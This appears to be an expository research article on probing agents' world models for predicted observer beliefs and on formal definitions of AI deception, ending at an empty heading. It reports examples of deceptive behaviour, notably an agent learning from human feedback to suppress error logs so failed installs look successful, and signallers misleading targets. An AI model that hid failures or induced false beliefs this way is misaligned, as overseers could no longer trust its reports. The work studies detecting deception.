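# Probing world models for what an agent predicts an observer will believe

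## World models, beliefs and probes

Some reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, also learn to predict the results of their actions. When such a program shares its surroundings with a person, what happens next often depends on what the person believes, so the program's predictions may come to include an estimate of those beliefs. Researchers can check for this estimate by probing, which means training a small second program to recover the person's beliefs from the first program's internal numbers, then testing whether it can.

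The simplest case involves a robot, a person, a key and two boxes. The person watches the key go into the red box and leaves the room. The robot then moves the key to the blue box. When the person comes back, they still believe that the key is in the red box. One question is whether anything inside the robot corresponds to that outdated belief, and not just to the key's real position. Another is whether the robot's predictions, before it moved the key, already covered what the person would believe on coming back.

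Psychologists have long tested children on this case. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) traces the test to Wimmer and Perner in 1983, and its best-known short form, the Sally–Anne task, to Baron-Cohen and colleagues in 1985. Anne moves a toy from Sally's basket to her own box while Sally is outside, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The experimenter also asks where the toy really is and where it was at the start. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), these extra answers help to rule out a child who gets Sally's belief right by chance.

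An experimenter can ask a child or a language model what it believes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs about its position, a key and a door both by questioning the model and from its internal activations. A robot that has learned only to move cannot answer questions, so the experimenter has to rely on its internal activations. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), existing world models have a similar limitation. They return a predicted state or reward for a proposed action, but have no interface for querying a current belief.

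### Agents that predict

A model-based agent trains a world model, which predicts how its environment will respond to an action, and uses it to learn or choose actions. Usage of the term varies, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which can be run forward step by step, from implicit ones, where a large network has learned predictive regularities but has no separate function for the dynamics. The explicit kind matters for the robot case because an experimenter can give the model an action the agent has not taken and see what it predicts.

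Such a model need not carry pictures of the room from one moment to the next. It carries a latent state, a vector of numbers in which it stores its summary of the situation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define the arrangement with two functions. With slightly different letters:

$$z_t = e(o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t)$$

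The encoder $e$ compresses all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far into the latent state $z_t$. The dynamics function $g$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Because $g$ needs no new observation, the agent can apply it repeatedly to its own output, with a new action each time. The resulting sequence of latent states is a rollout. (Oh reserves "trajectory" for sequences that happened in the real environment.) When the person leaves the room, the robot's model could produce one rollout that begins with moving the key and another that begins with leaving it alone, and both could continue until the person returns.

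Dreamer and MuZero, the two best-known families of such agents, train their latent states to predict different things. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train Dreamer's latent state so that the model can use it to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) train MuZero's latent state only to predict the reward, the value (roughly, the reward still to come) and the policy (which action the agent's search will favour). It need not contain enough detail to reconstruct the observation, or match the true state of the environment. Neither model is trained to predict an observer's belief. Dreamer's latent state could still encode that belief if it helped predict what the agent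 will see, such as the person walking to the red box, or the reward it will get. In MuZero, the belief would have to help predict rewards, values or the agent's own choices.

### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

A situation is partially observable for someone when their observations do not settle what state the world is in. The person in the example cannot see into closed boxes. What they can have is a belief state, the posterior probability of each world state given their history of observations and actions:

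$$b_t(s) = p(s_t = s \mid H_t)$$

Bayes' rule says how it changes when the believer acts and then observes something new:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto p(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for what the believer expects to happen, and the factor in front reweights the result by how well each state fits the new observation. While the person is out of the room, no observation favours either box, so only the sum can change the belief. If the person assumes that keys stay where people put them, all the probability remains on the red box. Someone who knew that the robot often tidies up would come back less sure that the keys were still there.

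An agent's latent state is in effect an attempt to form a belief state from the agent's own history. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, calls the exact belief state the ideal that recurrent latent models approximate. Given known dynamics and rewards, it is sufficient both for predicting future observations and for computing optimal values. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that other agents are part of the environment from one agent's position, so the unknown state that its belief must cover includes what the others know. This is probably the best general reason to expect a world model to represent an observer's belief. But it applies to the ideal belief state, whereas a trained latent state keeps what is useful for its training targets and may omit the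 observer's belief.

A first-order belief is a probability distribution over states of the world, such as the person's belief about the key. A second-order belief is an agent's estimate of another agent's first-order belief, such as the robot's estimate of what the person thinks about the key. A predicted observer belief is an agent's estimate of what another agent will believe later if the first agent takes a stated action. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses the broader term "mental world model" for an agent's representation of the mental states of users or other agents.

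A second-order belief can contain more than a single estimate of another agent's probabilities. Moreno and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. One player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and may listen before choosing. Half the time the tiger growls, and that player learns which door it is behind. A second player hears whether the tiger growled but not from which side. After a growl, the second player knows that the first is certain where the tiger is, but not which door the first has in mind. After silence, the second player knows that the first is still uncertain. In both cases, the second player's average estimate of the probability that the first assigns to the tiger being behind the left door is one half. An agent that kept only this average could not tell whether the first player was about to open a door or listen again.

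Papers number these levels differently. Moreno and colleagues count from zero, so their "first-order belief" is a second-order belief in the sense just given. Psychologists use "second-order false belief" for one level above that, which concerns what one person thinks another person thinks. *EnactToM* (2026) describes this as later to develop and substantially harder even for adults. The word "observer" also varies in meaning. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) it refers to the network that does the modelling, whereas in the robot case it refers to the person whose belief the agent may be modelling.

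### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small predictor that learns to recover a chosen quantity from a frozen agent's latent states. The experimenter freezes the agent, runs it through many variations of the case, and stores the latent state at every step. The experimenter then labels each stored state with the correct value of the quantity. For the robot, the label is the probability that the person gives to each box, which the experimenter works out from what the person has seen.

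In some episodes, the person must be away when the key is moved. If the person always stayed to watch, their belief about the key's position would always match its real position, and a probe that had found only the real position would score perfectly. Fitting a separate probe for the key's real position also helps, for much the same reason that the psychologist asks the child where the toy is.

Next comes the fitting. The plainest probe is linear, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives the usual form:

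$$\phi(z) = w^\top z + b$$

This is a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, plus a constant. With two boxes, a squashing function turns the sum into a probability for the red one. The experimenter adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the agent. A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. *LeWorldModel* (2026) explains that a linear probe tests whether the information is directly accessible, while a nonlinear probe tests whether it is present, though perhaps entangled with other things.

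Last, the experimenter tests the probe on episodes that were not used to fit it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give a worked example, with physical quantities in place of beliefs. They froze DreamerV3 and two other world models that had learned simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, and recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each task. Their probe for each coordinate of the physical state was a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They used 80% of the episodes for fitting and 20% for testing. They kept each episode whole because neighbouring steps look nearly alike, so a probe tested on steps from the episodes it was fitted to could do well through memorization. They also fitted probes to shuffled targets to measure the error when latent states and labels are unrelated. In most conditions the error for positions was between 0 and 7% of the shuffled error. Velocities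 were harder to predict, at 3 to 22%.

They also applied the fitted probes to latent states from rollouts, as a test for predicted beliefs would require, to decode what the agent's model predicts rather than what the agent registers now. On the cart task, when the models had learned from images, the decoded predictions diverged within 30 steps from what actually happened, even though DreamerV3 and another of the models could still earn high rewards. Predictions of an observer's beliefs would drift in the same way, so a probe could give a wrong answer because the model's dynamics are poor, even if the agent tracks the observer's current beliefs well.

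### What nobody seems to have tested

Searches of arXiv up to early December 2026 found related papers but no experiment that probes a Dreamer or MuZero agent for an observer's belief. The searches could have missed work published elsewhere.

The closest work on MuZero is *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), which fitted linear probes to the frozen latent states of a MuZero variant that plays the card game Skyjo. The best version recovered a little information about the opponent's face-down cards, with an $R^2$ of 0.168, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The opponent has not seen those cards either, so the probe tests for a fact about the world, not for anything the opponent knows or believes.

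Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes reserving part of a Dreamer-style agent's latent state for a teammate and training it to predict the teammate's next action, but reports no experiments. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, built a Dreamer-style agent for games with hidden information. It keeps a separate vector for each player, computed from that player's own observations. The opponent's vector therefore summarises the information the opponent has, rather than the agent's estimate of what the opponent believes.

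Probing work on language models has come closer to measuring what an agent predicts an observer will believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with two fairly small language models in which linear probes separately recovered what a story's protagonist believed and what was true in the story. But those models learned from text full of people with beliefs, and Dreamer and MuZero do not need such text for training.

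The missing test would require deciding what to probe for, where to probe and what success would show. The target depends on the purpose. For example, some definitions of deception involve what the agent expects the observer to believe after it acts, and for these a probe of the observer's present belief would not be enough. Depending on the architecture, the probe could read a latent state straight from the encoder, one several steps into a rollout or, in MuZero, one inside the search tree. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) has already decoded latent states from that tree into Gomoku boards.

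The hardest of these questions to settle is what a successful probe would show. The robot's latent state might only record where the key was when the door closed. In the two-box case, that record would match the person's belief in every episode where the person is away, so a probe could predict the belief with high accuracy by reading the record. We could not tell from the probe's accuracy whether the robot is estimating a belief or only remembering where the key used to be.

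## What definitions of deception require an agent to predict

The robot that moved the key to the blue box may have been tidying up or hiding the key from the person. The person comes back with the same false belief either way, but most people would call the robot deceptive only if it was hiding the key. What a probe would have to find therefore depends on the definition of deception.

Researchers often do not specify what an agent must predict for its behaviour to count as deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. Several existing formal definitions rely on the agent's behaviour or the observer's mistakes, so they do not require the agent to predict what the observer will believe. That prediction becomes necessary when a definition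 says that the agent must intend the observer to believe something false.

### Causing a decision

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, define deception in a structural causal game. This is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows showing what depends on what. Once chance has drawn a setting, such as a player's type, the setting and the players' policies determine everything else. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition $\phi$ if

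- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target has a false belief about $\phi$, and
- the signaller does not believe $\phi$.

The observer is the target of the deception. Belief and intention both have behavioural tests. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false. This behavioural belief depends only on what the agent does, not on what its latent state contains.

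An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

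Sahbane and colleagues illustrate their definition with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It sees its own type, then defends or retreats. The target sees the action but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for taking the action that its type prefers:

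| Signaller's type and action | Target attacks | Target does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium of the game, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3. It defends only to prevent the attack, so it intentionally causes the target's decision not to attack.

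Ward and colleagues' formal version of the test compares average payoffs. Always defending earns $0.9\times3+0.1\times2=2.9$. The honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak earns $0.9\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$. If the target were guaranteed never to attack a weak signaller, the honest policy would earn $0.9\times3+0.1\times3=3.0$ and become the better choice. Their definition counts only the smallest set of settings in which the guarantee has this effect. The guarantee is not needed when the signaller is strong, so a strong signaller does not count as intending the target's decision.

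The target, for its part, believes that the signaller is strong. It does not attack, which is what it would do if it had observed strength, and it would attack if it had observed weakness. When the signaller is weak, this belief is false, so the example meets the definition. But the signaller has not changed the target's mind. Both types defend, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{strong}\mid\text{defend})=\frac{1\times0.9}{1\times0.9+1\times0.1}=0.9,$$

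which is where the target started. Sahbane and colleagues describe the signaller as defending in order to signal strength, but an action that both types take carries no information about type.

By defending, a weak signaller deceives the target by keeping the target's probability that the signaller is strong from falling below 0.9. No signaller retreats in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the target would believe after a retreat. If the target assumed that only weak signallers retreat, a retreat would lower that probability to 0.

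### What the signaller believes

A weak signaller has observed that it is weak. By the behavioural test, it nevertheless has no belief about its own type. It does not believe that it is strong, because it would also have defended if it had observed weakness. It does not believe that it is weak, because it would also have defended if it had observed strength. (Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, where their definition calls for "strong". This is probably a slip, but by their test both statements are true.)

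Any agent that would act the same whether or not $\phi$ was true therefore meets the requirement that the signaller does not believe $\phi$. A signaller that had never seen its type would also meet it. In this game, the intention test happens to distinguish that signaller from one that knows its type. A signaller that did not know its type would earn 2.9 on average by defending. If it were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would still earn 2.9 by defending and only 2.1 by retreating, so it would still defend. By the test, it therefore did not defend in order to prevent an attack. But this result depends on the payoffs and is at best indirect evidence of what a signaller knows.

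In a second game from the same paper, the behavioural test does detect what the signaller knows. The signaller sees a number drawn from 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and reports a number to the target, which then bets on the true number. Usually the signaller gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets one number too high (counting 0 as one above 2). Suppose that on one of those occasions the number is 0 and the signaller reports 1. If it had seen a 1, it would have reported 2. Its report depends on the number it saw, so by the test it believes that the number is 0. In the war game, the signaller's knowledge made no difference to its action, so the test could not detect it.

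This matters if deception requires the deceiver to know the truth. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a deceptive agent must mislead another agent while privately representing the truth accurately, and researchers should be cautious about using the word "deception" where they cannot establish both. The weak signaller's behaviour in the war game cannot establish that it represents the truth accurately. A probe might establish this by recovering the signaller's type from its latent state. That would be evidence of a first-order belief, but it would not show what the signaller expected the target to think.

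### Measuring the observer's mistake

It is also possible to define deception without testing the agent at all. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider agents that learn from human feedback. A person compares records of what the agent did and chooses the better one, and the agent learns to produce more of what the person chooses. The person sees only part of what happened. Let $\vec s$ be the true sequence of states, $G(\vec s)$ its return (the total reward it deserves), $\vec o$ what the person sees, and $B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)$ the probability that the person then gives to each possible sequence $\vec s'$. If the states determine what the person sees, the return that the person expects is

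$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s').$$

The overestimation error is the amount by which this exceeds the true return:

$$E^+(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)-G(\vec s)\big).$$

Write $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^+(\pi)$ for the averages of these two quantities when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it raises both:

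$$\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. With the numbers they use in one experiment, the attempt succeeds half the time. The agent can log everything, or it can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. Success brings a total return of 11, a logged failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and stopping after the drivers 1. If the log ends after the drivers, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure, so the person expects a return of −2. The policies compare as follows:

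| Policy | Return the person expects | True return | Overestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding errors looks best to the person, so an agent that learns from this feedback will learn to hide them, even though logging everything is actually better. Hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation relative to logging everything. Hiding errors stops looking best only if the person assigns a hidden failure a probability above 5/6.

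The calculation uses a model of the person and a record of what happened. It doesn't require access to the agent's latent state or an assumption that the agent has beliefs. It gives the same result whether the agent has learned only that quiet logs earn more reward or predicts in detail how the person will read the log.

The approach works best here, because feedback can push an agent into misleading people without anyone, including the agent, intending it. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the states determine what the person sees. If the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation relative to the optimal one, or sacrifice true return while making the person underestimate the agent less, or both. They call the second failure overjustification. One example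 is producing long logs that the person does not want, just to prove that the work was done.

There is also evidence that people's own judgements of deception follow the effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, scored conversations between language models by how far the listener ended up from the truth, compared with where the listener began:

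$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of true facts, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's $n$ statements, and the bars denote the sum of the differences. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. This score correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.672 for a count of deceptive statements and 0.609 for a count of false ones.

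But the score would fail to detect the deception in the war game. When the signaller is weak, the target's probability of strength is 0.9 away from the truth both before and after the signaller defends, so the score is zero. Comparing the target's belief with its starting belief cannot show that the target is worse off than it would have been after a retreat.

Lang and colleagues' definition compares policies, so it can detect this. Suppose the return is 1 for a strong signaller and 0 for a weak one, and the target assigns a probability of 0.9 to the signaller being strong after a defence and 0 after a retreat. Always defending gives an average estimate of 0.9 and an average overestimation of $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Both are higher than under the honest policy, which gives 0.81 and 0, so always defending shows deceptive inflation.

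The result depends on the target interpreting a defence the same way under both policies. A target that knew it faced an honest signaller would take a defence as proof of strength. Its average estimate would then be 0.9 under the honest policy too, and always defending would no longer raise it. Lang and colleagues note that a person who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not overestimate it on average. Their definition therefore depends on an accurate model of how the observer interprets evidence. They also acknowledge that, in a complex environment, people form beliefs about only some features of a sequence of states, not the whole sequence.

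### For and against relying on behaviour

Lang and colleagues base their definition on one from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. Park and colleagues argue that a person misled by a system is no better off if philosophers conclude that the system had no beliefs. This is a strong argument for regulators or developers who want to prevent harm, because they can act on a pattern of misleading behaviour without waiting for a theory of machine minds or a working probe.

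Behavioural tests can also run automatically during training. Sahbane and colleagues used theirs as a shield that rejected any policy the test classified as deceptive, and the agent learned the best honest policy in both of their games. When they instead used training in which the signaller could not influence the target, it also learned the best honest policy in the war game. In the betting game it learned nothing useful, because influencing the target was its only way to earn reward. The shield checks every possible setting, which may be impractical in a larger environment, and they tested it only in games that last one step.

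The intention test has worked on reinforcement learners that cannot answer questions. Ward and colleagues apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put a coin in front of it, it still ran to the end, so by the test it did not intend to collect the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was nearby, so it did intend to collect the coin. The researchers did not need to know what either agent's network had stored.

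Ward and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, this test agrees with one based on the agent's own model of the world. The agent must choose an optimal policy after every possible change to its environment, and switch policies only when doing so is strictly better. Few trained agents are likely to meet these conditions exactly. A frozen Dreamer agent, for example, can respond to a guarantee only if it observes the guarantee and its training prepared it to respond. If nothing in the war game indicates that the target will not attack, a weak signaller will keep defending even if the target is guaranteed not to. Retraining it under the guarantee would produce a new agent, whose behaviour would not establish what the original agent intended.

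An intervention can also change more than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues describe GPT-4 translating French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refusing when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Alternatively, the model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or naming it may have led the model to give harmlessness more weight than helpfulness.

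A further objection to behavioural definitions, from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), is that they can establish that a system produces deceptive outcomes but leave open whether deception explains why the system chose that behaviour. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), avoiding all talk of mental states makes it difficult to consider strategic deception at all. But the same paper takes a fairly behavioural view of mental states, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict what it does.

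How much a probe could add therefore depends partly on what a belief is. Park and colleagues distinguish two philosophical positions. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Representationalists also require an internal state that has content and affects what the believer does. A probe is useful to a dispositionalist mainly for predicting behaviour that nobody has yet seen, while a representationalist needs to find the internal state as part of showing that there is a belief.

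Both positions allow behavioural evidence, which may be enough when an agent's actions vary with what it knows, as in the betting game. It is not enough in cases like the war game, where the agent would defend whether or not it knew its own type.

### The prediction that intent requires

Sahbane and colleagues' definition requires the signaller to cause the target's decision. A weak signaller could learn that it gets 2 after defending and 1 after retreating, represent nothing about what the target thinks, and still satisfy the definition. Lang and colleagues' definition uses the observer's belief, but takes it from a model of the observer.

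Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their own survey called *AI Deception*, propose a definition that does not require intent but comes closer to requiring knowledge of the agent's internal state. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the signaller's own. The last condition depends on the signaller's first-order belief, which the behavioural test could not provide in the war game. The definition still does not require the signaller to estimate what the receiver believes.

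The traditional philosophical definition, from which Sahbane and colleagues begin, is more demanding. Under it, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The intended outcome is the belief itself, whereas in their formal version it is a decision.

Whether this requires a prediction depends on how intention is defined. If the behavioural test is enough, an experimenter could fix the observer's belief and see whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues' main definition instead applies the test inside the agent's model of the world. They illustrate why with a case from the philosophical literature, in which Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian was someone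 else.

Under this subjective definition, they prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model, its action causes that outcome and the outcome lies on a path to something it values. If the outcome is an observer's belief, the agent's model must contain a chain from its action to that belief and from the belief to its reward. Deception defined this way therefore requires the agent to predict what the observer will believe. A model that goes directly from action to reward might support the same behaviour, but an agent with that model could not intend to deceive in this sense.

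The simplest quantity to look for is the difference that the agent's choice makes to the predicted belief. Let $\hat b_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a)$ be the probability that, according to the agent's model, the observer will give to $\phi$ after $k$ more steps if the agent takes action $a$ in latent state $z_t$. For an alternative action $a'$, the difference is

$$\Delta=\hat b_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a)-\hat b_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a').$$

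In the war game, let $\phi$ be the proposition that the signaller is strong. If a weak signaller predicts the target's beliefs correctly, $\Delta$ for defending instead of retreating is $0.9-0=0.9$. In the betting game, suppose that the true number is 0 and let $\phi$ be the proposition that it is 1. If the target knows the signaller's policy, it gives $\phi$ a probability of 0.9 after a report of 1 and 0 after a report of 0, so $\Delta$ is also 0.9. Reporting 1 in the betting game raises the target's probability for $\phi$ from one third to 0.9, but defending in the war game leaves it unchanged. A probe that compared the predicted belief only with the target's present belief would therefore detect the deception in the betting game but miss it in the war game.

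For some planners, such as those in *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), the observer's belief is part of the state, so an experimenter could calculate $\Delta$ directly. For Dreamer or MuZero, the experimenter would have to estimate $\Delta$ by using a probe to decode the predicted belief from two rollouts that begin with different actions. The experimenter also has to choose which alternative to compare against. Sahbane and colleagues compare the signaller's policy with the honest one, while Lang and colleagues' theorem uses the policy that is actually best for the person. For the robot with the key, the obvious alternative is to leave the key where it is.

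But in the robot's case, $\Delta$ is zero. The person is out of the room and will come back believing that the key is in the red box, whether or not the robot moves it. Moving the key makes that belief false by changing the world, and leaves the belief as it was. To cover this case, the experimenter also needs $\hat p_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a)$, the probability that the agent's model gives to $\phi$ itself at that later moment. The predicted error is then

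$$\varepsilon(a)=\hat b_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a)-\hat p_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a).$$

With $\phi$ as "the key is in the red box", a robot that predicts correctly predicts an error of $1-0=1$ if it moves the key and $1-1=0$ if it leaves it. In the war game, the errors are 0.9 for defending and 0 for retreating. The comparison works in both cases, but it requires two readings from each rollout, one of what the observer will believe and one of what will be true.

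## Specifying the observer's belief that a probe should recover

To fit a probe, an experimenter needs a label for every latent state. The key's position is easy to label because a simulator tracks it. The person's belief is harder to label because "what the observer believes" could mean the probability that the person actually assigns to the key being in the red box, the probability that an ideal Bayesian would assign after seeing what the person saw, or the probability that the robot expects the person to assign.

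In the original story, all three are close to 1. Now suppose the person looked back through a window and saw the robot move the key, but the robot never noticed the window. The person believes the key is in the blue box, as an ideal Bayesian would, while the robot still expects the person to believe it is in the red one. Or suppose the person didn't see the move, but has a poor memory and comes back with no idea which box held the key. An ideal Bayesian would still be sure the key is in the red box. The robot's expectation would depend on what it has learned about the person's memory.

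To judge whether the robot was deceptive, we need to know what it expected the person to believe. If the robot moved the key to mislead a person who was watching through the window, it tried to deceive them and failed, and the person's real belief does not reveal the attempt. But the robot's expectation is the only one of the three that an experimenter cannot work out from outside the robot, so the experimenter has to fit the probe to a substitute.

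One solution is to fit the probe on episodes in which the robot should predict the person's belief correctly, then test it on episodes in which the robot should get that belief wrong. The fitting episodes would include many in which the person is away when the key moves, but none with a window that the robot hasn't noticed. In the window episodes, a probe that recovers the robot's expectation should still give a high probability to red. Scoring the probe against the person's real belief would count this correct reading as an error.

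### How an expectation can go wrong

An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still misjudge an observer, because it has to guess what the observer sees. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, study games in which players have hidden roles and infer each other's roles from their actions. Their agent estimates the probability that an observer gives to each role $z$:

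$$\hat b_{t+1}(z)\propto \pi(a_t\mid \hat o, z)\,\hat b_t(z)$$

Here $\pi(a_t\mid\hat o,z)$ is the probability that a player with role $z$ would take action $a_t$ after observing $\hat o$, and $\hat o$ is the agent's guess at what the observer thinks the agent can see. In most of the games, the agent uses its own observation for $\hat o$. In Avalon, where the agent may need to mislead some observers and inform others, a learned module predicts $\hat o$ for each observer.

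Suppose the agent walks towards a safe that the observer doesn't know about. Given the safe, a spy would walk that way with probability 0.6 and an innocent player with probability 0.2. If the agent uses its own observation to predict the observer's belief, it will expect the observer's probability of "spy" to rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But the observer sees someone walking down an empty corridor, which either role might do, and stays at 0.5. The probe should recover the agent's prediction of 0.75. Sane and colleagues also derive a bound on how errors in $\hat o$ carry through several belief updates. This matters for predicted beliefs because errors have more steps to build up in a longer prediction.

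People also depart from Bayes' rule. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a virtual learner that estimates what its human teacher thinks it knows. The teacher sorts cards into two bins according to a rule, and the learner comments after each card. The learner compares several models of the teacher and gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's choices. Some of the models include the representativeness heuristic (here, a tendency to choose cards that resemble the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives) and confirmation bias (here, an expectation that the learner's comments will be about the rule being taught). With a simulated biased teacher, the learner eventually gave the correct model a probability of 0.99.

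In their study with 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards for this learner than for two learners that did not model the teacher's beliefs, which is evidence that the estimates were useful. But the study compared ways of teaching, so it does not show how closely the estimates matched what the teachers thought.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An agent's expectation can also be uncertain. Suppose the person looks back through the window in one episode out of five, and the robot knows this but can never tell when it happens. The robot's best prediction is a 0.8 probability that the person is sure of red and a 0.2 probability that the person is sure of blue, which is different from expecting the person to be 80% sure of red.

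The definition of nested beliefs from Moreno and colleagues allows for this difference. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world and $H_t(i)$ the history of player $i$'s observations and actions. Then

$$B^0_t(i)=p\big(S_t\mid H_t(i)\big),\qquad B^{l}_t(i)=p\big(B^{l-1}_t(j)_{j\neq i}\mid H_t(i)\big)\ \text{ for } l\geq 1.$$

Their superscripts start from zero, so $B^0$ is a first-order belief and $B^1$ a second-order belief. The robot's $B^1$ is not a single probability for the red box but a distribution over the probabilities that the person might give to it. A predicted observer belief takes the same form, with a later time and a proposed action:

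$$p\big(B^0_{t+k}(j)\mid H_t(i),a\big).$$

The quantity $\hat b_{t+k}(\phi\mid z_t,a)$, which the comparison between two actions used, is the average of such a distribution.

Moreno and colleagues train agents to form these beliefs. As each agent plays, a recurrent network compresses the agent's history into a code, a vector of numbers. After the episode, the training procedure has access to the true state and to every player's history. The first-order part learns to give a high probability to the true state.

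The second-order part needs a target that stands for the other player's belief. To produce one, agent $i$ runs its own belief network on player $j$'s history, which gives what $i$ would have believed in $j$'s place. It then draws $K$ states from that belief and learns to predict all of them together from its own history, by minimizing

$$\mathcal L^1=-\mathbb E\,\log p\big(s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(K)}\mid \hat b(i)\big),$$

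where $\hat b(i)$ is the code for $i$'s own history. When the trained model generates states, it first draws a hidden variable, which stands for one belief that $j$ might hold, and then draws $K$ states from that belief. Predicting $j$'s code directly would be simpler, but two codes can be far apart as vectors even when they stand for similar beliefs.

The target is therefore neither what $j$ believed nor what an ideal Bayesian would have believed. If $j$ forgets half of what it sees, the target stays the same. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) makes a similar choice for agents that try to make their intentions clear. Persiani and Hellström assume that the observer's model has the same structure as the agent's own, though its probabilities may differ, because an agent generally doesn't know what model an observer uses to interpret it.

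An experimenter could adapt the training method to label a frozen agent's latent states. They would fit a probe for the key's position, feed the robot what the person saw, and use the probe's output as the label for the person's belief. This label would reflect how the robot draws conclusions, including its mistakes, and would be less reliable if the person's viewpoint were unlike any in the robot's training. The method also assumes that the robot predicts other people's beliefs by working out what it would believe in their position, which it may not do.

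### Why an average is not enough

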